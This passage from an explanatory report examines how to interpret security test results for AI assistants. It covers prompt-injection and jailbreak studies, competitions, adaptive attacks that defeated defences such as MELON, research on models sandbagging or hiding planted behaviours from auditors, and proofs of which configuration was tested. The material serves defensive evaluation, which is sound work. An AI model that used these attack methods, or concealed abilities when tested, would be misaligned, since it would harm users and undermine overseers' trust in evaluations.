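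### Why 520 attacks may count as far fewer

Twenty rewordings of one trick tend to succeed or fail together, so the second rewording adds little to the first. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. If attacks come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

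effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the vendor's 520 attacks come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they count as about 153 independent attacks, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. If the 520 are instead 104 Garak prompts with five replies each, a correlation of 0.5 among the replies to each prompt leaves 173 effective trials and a limit of 1.7 percent. If the five replies always agree, there are 104 effective trials and the limit is 2.8 percent. Kaur treats using the effective number of trials in place of the actual number as a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the published figure.

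In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute measured how repetitive real test sets are. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and checked whether the prompts clustered. On their scale, 0.5 means a random scatter and values near 1 mean tight clusters. Garak's "Latent Injection" prompts, the most relevant to the email assistant, scored 0.88. Three parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

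They then ran four Garak test sets on two small language models and estimated how many distinct groups the prompts formed. Counting each prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, the vendor's 520 attacks amount to 93 independent samples, and the limit rises to 3.2 percent. The inferred groups largely matched people's judgment of which prompts were alike, so the clustering is probably real, but the exact factor may not carry over to other models or attacks.

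*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a milder case. Its 200 harmful questions amount to 162 effectively different ones, so an interval calculated as if all 200 were independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.11. The true redundancy could be higher, because *FUSE* compares strings of characters and counts a reworded question as a different one. Comparing meanings seems the better check for attacks on AI systems, where rewording is a standard technique.

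### When the test differs from real use

The upper limit covers only attacks from the same source as the ones in the test. For example, an assistant might obey hidden instructions in Portuguese but ignore them in English. A scanner that writes only English emails would find nothing, however many it sent, while an attacker who writes in Portuguese would succeed every time.

Kaur compared two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real messages. Most people who use chatbots are not attacking them, so a good set of attacks should look unusual, and the low score is only weak evidence against the test sets. The test prompts need to be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

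The system may also behave differently during the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied an extreme form of this, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three others harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. A second team, which did not know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the two trained to do worse.

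The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and cleared only one model, which was hiding its abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. The red team had designed both the hidden flaws and the harmless oddities to fool the investigators, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (counting a practice round) and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

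The study concerned concealed ability rather than prompt injection, but a model that recognized a security test could similarly resist attacks during the test and follow them outside it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation. Scans probably miss vulnerabilities more often for ordinary reasons. For example, if the vendor's engineers switched off outgoing mail in the test account, every attack that tries to forward an invoice would fail, and the scan would find nothing.

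### Testing the test on a known weakness

The vendor could catch the mistake with the outgoing mail by testing a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. It could remove the assistant's filters, add an instruction to obey every email, and run the same 520 attacks in the same test account. If none succeeds, the original clean result is no evidence that the assistant is secure. If 52 succeed, the vendor can estimate q₁ at about 10 percent for that degree of weakness. To estimate q₀, it would also need to scan a system it has good reason to think is sound.

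*NetInjectBench* has a control of this kind. The same attack scenarios produced unsafe actions 82.5 percent of the time with no defense and 0 percent of the time with the best defense, so the zero can't be the result of attacks that never work.

A larger example is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI. In July 2026, the researchers tested the safeguards of leading models with 1,000 attacks, which software made by randomly combining 67 jailbreak techniques. They tried the attacks on requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of these domains. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none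 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two weak models serve as positive controls for the two clean results. If Claude Fable 5 were as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attack would have a 1.8 percent chance of success, and 1,000 independent attacks would all fail about once in 77 million tests. Near-duplicate attacks weaken this evidence a lot. With the worst factor that Llewellyn and colleagues found, 5.6, the chance of a clean result rises to about 4 percent. Even so, it is hard to believe that the two models are equally weak against these attacks.

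Grok 4.5 fell to universal jailbreaks in four domains, but testing found none in biology, so a customer shouldn't assume that a clean result for one kind of request applies to another. A control taken from another company's product also can't show that the attacks would find a weakness specific to the product being tested.

The third limit is the judge, which missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues checked it against 600 replies that people had labeled. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests could score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent cutoff. All the real jailbreaks in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older Grok model, so the check doesn't show how often the judge misses jailbreaks of the strongest models. For the email vendor, a 23.6 percent miss rate would raise the limit from 0.57 to 0.75 percent.

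Other researchers plant flaws on purpose and count how many an investigator finds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat access, the agent found the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

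These detection rates are low, and they are among the few that have been measured. An investigator that misses about two flaws in three provides weak evidence when it reports none. The study tested for hidden habits rather than security holes, and a scanner for prompt injection might do better or worse. Every model had a flaw and the agent always made ten guesses, so the study gives no false-alarm rate, and nobody can calculate a full likelihood ratio from it.

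Running the same investigator again would help less than one might hope. With ordinary chat access, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool found up to 87 percent of behaviors in models that had learned them from written descriptions, but did much worse on models that had learned them from example conversations. A developer can thus get a misleadingly high detection rate by planting behaviors that are easy to find.

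Positive controls need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on a smaller language model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behavior was not planted well enough, rather than that the tool missed it.

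For software built around a model, real vulnerabilities can serve as controls. *AgentXploit* (2026) assembles 72 publicly disclosed flaws from 12 AI agent projects. It pairs each vulnerable version with a fixed environment and a program that checks whether an attack worked. A vendor could run its tool on such a set and publish the share of flaws it found. Since the flaws are public, the training data of a tool's language model might include some of them if the model is recent, which would inflate the share.

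### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Software testers faced the problem of rare failures before AI developers did. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme (2018) reported in *Assurance in Software Testing* that practitioners were asking what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it finds no bugs.

*STADS* (2018) proposes an answer from ecology. It treats each path through the program's code as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will discover a new one. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If a million inputs reach 4,000 paths, and 20 of those paths are reached only once, the chance that the next input reaches a new path is about 20 in a million. Because the estimate is based on paths, it can be calculated even when testing has produced no crashes.

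*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of inference for vulnerabilities. It argues that after 300 hours of fuzzing without a discovery, nobody knows what to believe about how many remain. Testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and the ecological methods assume an independence that program outputs lack. For language models, it is also unclear what would take the place of a path through the code.

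*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible reply, including replies it doesn't give. Someone with access to these probabilities can measure the chance that an attack produces a particular harmful answer, even if the answer never appears. The paper's forecast depends on the few attacks most likely to produce such an answer.

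The method converts each attack's chance of success, p, to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It plots each against the logarithm of the share of attacks that score at least as high, fits a straight line and extends it to a much larger number of attacks. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is impressive for events not seen in testing, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 1 percent risk and a 10 percent risk. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, that the highest scores follow the straight line, and that attackers do not adapt.

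Outsiders often can't see a model's probabilities and have to work from its replies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried each of 159 harmful requests 100 times and predicted how many would succeed within 1,000 tries. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share A of the requests has succeeded after n tries, the predicted share after N tries is

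1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. With A at 60 percent after 100 tries and α at 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is about 80 percent. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

But these were easy targets. In every combination, at least 72 percent of the requests succeeded within 1,000 tries, so the study provides little evidence about systems that rarely fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied an adapted version of the method to attacks in which many requests never succeeded in 100 tries. The Beta curve did not fit, because some requests succeeded almost every time and others hardly ever. When no attack succeeds, the best fit is a success rate of zero. Feng and colleagues' method therefore can't give the email vendor a useful forecast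 from its clean result.

### Attackers don't choose at random

These calculations treat attacks as random draws from some source, but an attacker picks the ones most likely to work and needs only one to succeed. The techniques that Timm and colleagues collected can form more than 100 million combinations. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations works, the upper limit on the share that work is 0.3 percent, so about 300,000 could still work.

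Timm and colleagues also measured how much choosing helps. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 attacks from the same techniques without tailoring them to any particular model. The table shows how many became universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
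| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert choice raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the objection is correct about the numbers, and a limit calculated from random attacks can be far too low for a skilled attacker.

The expert still did best where random attacks had done best (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of weak model and domain), and found nothing in the two models where the random search had found nothing. This is some reason to treat a clean random result as a sign that a model is stronger than others. But the evidence comes from one expert using a fixed list of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would also learn from each refusal.

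Cost estimates have the same problem. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two clean models, they give a lower limit of $14,200, with 95 percent confidence. A customer can interpret a dollar figure more easily than a percentage, but these figures assume that an attacker has the same toolkit and tries combinations in random order. An attacker who chooses combinations better could pay much less.

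A vendor can get a limit that does apply to skilled attackers if it samples attackers instead of attacks. Each independent campaign then counts as one trial, and the formula stays the same. Ten failed campaigns give an upper limit of 26 percent on the share of such attackers who would succeed, and lowering the limit to 5 percent takes 59 failed campaigns. These limits apply only to attackers with similar skill, access and budget. A customer would still learn more about skilled attackers from ten experts who each spent a week attacking the email assistant and failed than from the 520 messages, even though 26 percent looks much worse than 0.57 percent.

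## How results change with the attacker's skill and number of attempts

Real attackers can learn from each failure, unlike the expert in FAR.AI's test, who worked from a fixed list. Someone who wants to hijack the email assistant can buy a subscription, send hostile messages to their own mailbox, and reword the ones the assistant ignores until one works, all before writing to a customer.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defense

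In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Security researchers still judge systems this way, because designs leak and anyone who can use a product can learn a lot about it by experimenting. A further reason, given in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), is that if testers use an attacker that lacks knowledge or computing power, their result reflects the attacker's limits as well as the strength of the defense.

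Researchers measured how much it helps an attacker to know how a defense works. They tested MELON, which guards against prompt injection by running an AI agent twice. In the second run, the agent only has to summarize the material it has read. If it takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. An automated search given no information about MELON got past it 76 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the search full details of the defense, it found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

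A static test can't adapt like this, and it goes out of date. Developers train their models against published attacks, so those attacks stop working even if the underlying weakness remains. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed prompt injections no longer succeeded against leading models by mid-2025. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard attack from AgentDojo never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Their adaptive search broke the same model in 75 percent of scenarios, typically after about 58 tries.

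Testing a new model on old attacks can also make it look more secure than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 6 and 59 percent of them, depending on the subject, and GPT-6 Astra refused between 91 and 98 percent. Better training probably explains some of that gap, but the attackers had practiced on the older models and never on Astra, so the comparison favored Astra. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but this addresses a different problem, that Astra might have learned to recognize one attacker's style.

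### Twelve defenses, most of them broken

Before *The Attacker Moves Second* was published in October 2025, people who proposed a defense mostly tested it against lists of known attacks or with generic attack software. The paper's 14 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that could adapt to each one. The defenses relied on extra instructions to the model, special training, filters, or hidden checks like MELON's.

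Most of the attacks came from software that used the score of each attempt to write the next. In one version, a language model received earlier attempts with their scores and wrote improved ones, up to 800 per scenario.

Most of the 12 defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. For example, MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time. The PIGuard filter did better than most defenses, but the search still beat it 71 percent of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain these numbers.

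They also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors the humans because it compares a crowd with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the search beat the other two. So in 2025, automated search was about as good as a capable individual and worse than a crowd.

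These results show that a defense can have a near-zero attack success rate on a static test and still give almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. The email vendor's clean result could be an example. The results don't show how well a current commercial product with several layers of protection would do, because most of these were research defenses tested one at a time, often on models that are now old.

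### What 464 people achieved in three weeks

The security company Gray Swan ran another public competition, this time on finished models from the leading developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

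Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This growth would have slowed if participants had been running out of ideas. The totals therefore depend partly on when the organizers closed the competition, and a customer can't treat them as a count of each model's weaknesses.

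The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8 percent of submitted attempts but 3.2 percent of all attempts, which is the base Dziemian and colleagues use.

The participants' skill varied. One participant wrote every version of an attack template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models in the competition. The researchers also tested Opus 4.5 against attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, and none succeeded. So even many failed attacks from people who can break only weak models are poor evidence about a strong model's security.

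Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. This is reasonable with respect to access, but the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so a more skilled attacker with the same access could do better.

### One model with several truthful scores

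By the fall of 2026, even the attacks that people had devised for Gray Swan's competition were becoming less effective. Fewer than 1 percent of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether developers had solved prompt injection, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger automated attacker.

They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and the attacker controls part of the text the booking tool returns. The attacker wins if the agent then records a specific set of blood pressure and heart rate readings in an unrelated health app. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool and fills in nearly every detail correctly.

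The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent writes an injection, tests it, sees the score and tries again, making up to 20 attempts per scenario, or up to 320 across the group. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attempts so far. They start with strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model.

Gemini 4 Argon, DeepMind's most robust model in the study, got very different scores depending on which model the attacking agents ran on, how many attempts they had and what they could see.

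| Model that ran the attack | What it could see of Argon's reasoning | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash | Nothing | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Everything | 150 | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nothing | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nothing | 320 | 66% |

A second comparison in the same paper gives 99.1 percent instead of 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 100 scenarios, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 87 percent result and 9 points for the 66 percent result, so chance doesn't explain the decline.

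All of these scores are true. A developer that had only the three weaker attackers could have reported a clean result after up to 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. A better attacker would have disproved the implied conclusion that the model was secure with the same number of attempts. The study also supports a fifth score, the share of individual attempts that Gemini 4 Argon resisted. The strongest attacker made between 24,000 and 30,000 attempts to get its 34 successes, assuming it used its full budget wherever it failed, so the model resisted about 99.9 percent of them.

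An attacker does even better when it can reuse what worked before. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, the target withstood 150 attempts in 35 percent of scenarios. That figure fell to 5 percent when the attacker could save each success and reuse the idea in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario can therefore make a system look much more secure than it would be against an attacker that builds on earlier successes.

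Every attacker succeeded against the weaker targets. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three leading open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), resisted the strongest attacker in only 1 to 5 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 1 percent within 320. They resisted the three weaker attackers in only 3 to 9 percent. A modestly skilled attacker is therefore enough to expose a weak system, but testers need a very skilled one to tell a strong system from a slightly stronger one.

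These figures describe models, not the products customers use. In the main test, Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's outer defenses, meaning the safety classifiers and other protections against prompt injection that work outside the model. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 then beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89 percent of scenarios. In a small side test with the defenses on, it succeeded against the same model in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 attempts each. The outer defenses may account for much of that difference, but the scenarios and budgets also differed, so the study can't show how much.

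The researchers also deliberately chose harmless, unrelated actions as the attackers' goals, to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all rather than whether it recognizes a dangerous request. A model that records a false heart rate might still refuse to forward an invoice to a stranger, but an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. The email vendor's customers would still need a test with harmful goals.

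Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models which are good at other kinds of hacking also make better prompt-injection attackers, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the five attackers at both hacking and prompt injection, but GLM-5.3 did no better than Kimi K3 at attacking Gemini 4 Argon, despite scoring far higher on the hacking test. A narrower finding is well supported, that replacing the attacker with a newer model lowered the scores of all seven unchanged targets. A robustness score can therefore become outdated when someone else releases a better model.

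### Measuring effort in hours and prize money

Testers can also report how much work the first successful attack took. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the later model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the earlier one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

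Later reported times are also in hours. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had specified, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Penligent, a security company, writes that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. The systems and requests differ too much to establish a trend, but these figures provide no evidence of another 40-fold gain.

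The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a UK AISI researcher, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Developers had concentrated their defenses on a few subjects. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Expert hours also stop being a good measure of an attacker's effort when software does the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who has such a tool pays for computing time instead of human labor.

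In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers to most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That version also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

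The two rounds involved similar amounts of work but had different results. Both the filters and the participants had changed between rounds, so neither result is a general measure of the effort needed to break the classifiers. The results still show why a company should publish the hours worked and the number of participants along with the prize. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a $15,000 prize went unclaimed because 200 capable people tried and failed, which would be good evidence of security, or because nobody tried, which would be almost no evidence.

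Gray Swan's competition had a $40,000 prize pool, which works out at less than $5 for each successful attack. Criminals might have to pay more, since participants also competed for fun and reputation, but these attacks were clearly not scarce.

Developers sometimes report their own effort instead. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, counting only the computing used to run the model under attack. The attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which outsiders cannot. But the search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block, so the hours measure how hard OpenAI looked rather than how long the finished system can resist attack. To learn that, a customer needs to know how many hours attackers spent without success after the last repair.

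### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Like Microsoft's red team, OpenAI aims to make attacks difficult rather than impossible. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it wants finding them to take considerable time and effort.

Making attacks require more skill and more attempts is a sensible goal. Most attackers are not experts with a week to spend on an attack, and Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, still recommend filters because they stop some unskilled attackers. Extra attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. If an attacker needs 300 tries, a company that monitors accounts may be able to block them after 50, but it can't do this if the attack works the first time.

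Defenses don't always make attacks harder, so each one has to be tested. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, a defense called MELON lowered the success rate for five of the six model settings in its challenge, in one case from 11.1 to 0.4 percent of submissions. Spotlighting, which uses markers to help a model tell trusted text from untrusted text, coincided with a higher success rate in four of six. Each comparison covers only one task, and participants may have tried harder in some challenges than in others. Still, if a vendor claims that its filter makes attacks harder, customers can reasonably ask for the success rates with and without it. They should also ask how the filter affects ordinary work. On the AgentDojo benchmark, adding the PIGuard filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 74 to 39 percent.

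The argument that effort deters attackers is weakest where attackers can reuse what they find. Six hours of expert work is a lot for one forbidden answer, but little for a jailbreak that works for thousands of people. Likewise, an injection that works against one company's email assistant will probably work against the same assistant at other companies, and the attacker can send it to all of them with almost no extra effort. An assessment of a product with many customers therefore has to compare the effort needed for the first success with what an attacker could gain from all those customers together.

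Attacks also take fewer resources over time. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure in the way cryptography is, where an attack would need more computing power than anyone has. A developer can still defend a product's security by citing the resources an attack would take, but it should date that estimate and repeat the test when better attackers appear.

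### How to word a result

A success rate means little unless we also know who the attacker was, what access they had and how many attempts they could make. In the strongest attack on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, sixteen cooperating agents running on the same model achieved 34 of 100 harmless goals, with up to 320 attempts at each. The agents could see the target's actions but not its reasoning, and the target's outer defenses were off.

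The email vendor could write something similar: "In November 2026 two outside testers spent two weeks attacking the finished assistant with all its filters on. They knew how the filters worked and could see every action the assistant took. They tried 50 ways to make it send private data to a stranger, with up to 300 attempts at each, and three of the 50 worked. We have since fixed those three, and the testers spent two more days attacking the repaired version without success."

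A company that worries about criminals with a few weeks to spare can compare this statement with the attackers it expects. It can also see that the vendor tested for only two days after the repairs, compared with two weeks before them, and ask for more testing. Some customers will still prefer a vendor that reports "520 automated attacks and none succeeded", because that sounds better.

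## How to prove which system was tested and whether it is the one in use

The email vendor's improved statement describes an attack on "the finished assistant with all its filters on". A customer who reads it in March has to trust that the testers attacked that system in November and that the same system is reading the company's mail now.

### What can change after a test

The assistant's behavior depends on more than the model. The vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt) specify how the model should treat emails, and filters remove some hostile messages. The connected tools and permissions determine how much damage a successful injection can do, including what data the assistant can leak. These components and the model version make up the configuration, and a test result applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked.

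The vendor might later reword the system prompt, loosen a filter that blocked too much legitimate mail, connect a calendar, or let the assistant send messages without approval. The company that runs the model can also change it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) mentions fine-tuning (extra training) and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a busy provider may send some requests to a different model. Providers also choose default system prompts and the temperature, which sets how random the replies are. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), they usually don't document these choices.

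Even an update meant to improve security can introduce a weakness. In the research that Zorz reported, training AI agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. A vendor that shipped such an update could no longer rely on an earlier clean test result.

Developers therefore need to test again after a change. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. Repeating old jailbreaks can show that known vulnerabilities are still fixed, but only a new search can find vulnerabilities that the new model introduced.

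Two people can also use different configurations on the same day. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If OpenAI put an outside tester's account in that group, the tester would be attacking a stricter system than most customers use.

### Bare models, protected models and finished products

Testers can attack a model alone, a model with its safeguards, or the finished product that a customer buys. DeepMind's main study of Gemini 4 Argon tested the model alone, with the outer defenses off. Anthropic's bug bounty for its constitutional classifiers tested a model with safeguards. The two weeks of attacks described in the email vendor's improved statement would test a finished product.

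Results from one kind of test are weak evidence about the others. An easily hijacked model may do little harm if its actions need approval, while a much more robust model could be dangerous in a product that lets it forward any file to anyone.

Capability tests instead measure how much a model could help an attacker without safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results are strong evidence that the models are capable hackers, but no evidence about whether someone can hijack an email assistant built on them or whether an ordinary user could get the same help past OpenAI's safeguards.

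In spring 2026, UK AISI tested both GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and its safeguards. The model completed a 32-step simulated break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute warned that such results don't necessarily reflect what the public can use, and that it evaluated the safeguards separately. The safeguards evaluation produced a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop. A vendor that writes "our model was tested by the UK AI Security Institute" should say which of these tests it means.

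### Four kinds of proof

A developer can support a statement about what it tested in several ways, which require different amounts of trust.

| Method | What it can prove | What a customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | Two copies of a model are identical | That the product runs the copy with that fingerprint |
| Signed test log | Who issued the log, and that nobody has edited it since | That the signer recorded real tests and left none out |
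| Test inside secure hardware | A stated program, run on a stated model and data, gave a stated result | The maker of the hardware, and the hardware's resistance to tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a published fingerprint produced stated outputs | The cryptography, and the software that checks the proof |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in a model's file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The calculation takes little computing even for the largest models. If a developer publishes a model's fingerprint and outside testers calculate the same fingerprint from the file they attacked, the testers had the right model.

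Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders never see the file, and the developer could publish one model's fingerprint while serving another. The email vendor could also publish fingerprints of its system prompt, filter rules and list of permissions. Customers could then see when the vendor declares a change, but they would still have to trust the vendor to report changes honestly.

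**Signed logs.** The vendor can sign its test log with a secret digital key, which takes almost no computation for a model of any size. If someone later deletes a successful attack from the log, the signature no longer matches. However, a vendor can sign an invented log as easily as a real one, or run ten tests and sign only the log with the best result. An outside tester's signature helps guard against invented logs. To reduce selective reporting, the vendor can announce each test in a public register before running it, so that outsiders can notice if a result is missing.

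A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program was run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these environments to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other. The developer wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

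The hardware starts a published program, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement that links the key to the program. The developer and the auditor both check this statement. The developer then encrypts the model with the key, the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, and each sends its files to the sealed environment. The hardware decrypts the files, calculates their fingerprints, and runs the test. Finally, it signs a second statement that links the fingerprints to the score and publishes it in a public log.

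Under the same scheme, customers can use the model inside secure hardware that loads it only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score. Customers can therefore check that the model they use in March is the one tested in November, though not necessarily that the rest of the system is the same.

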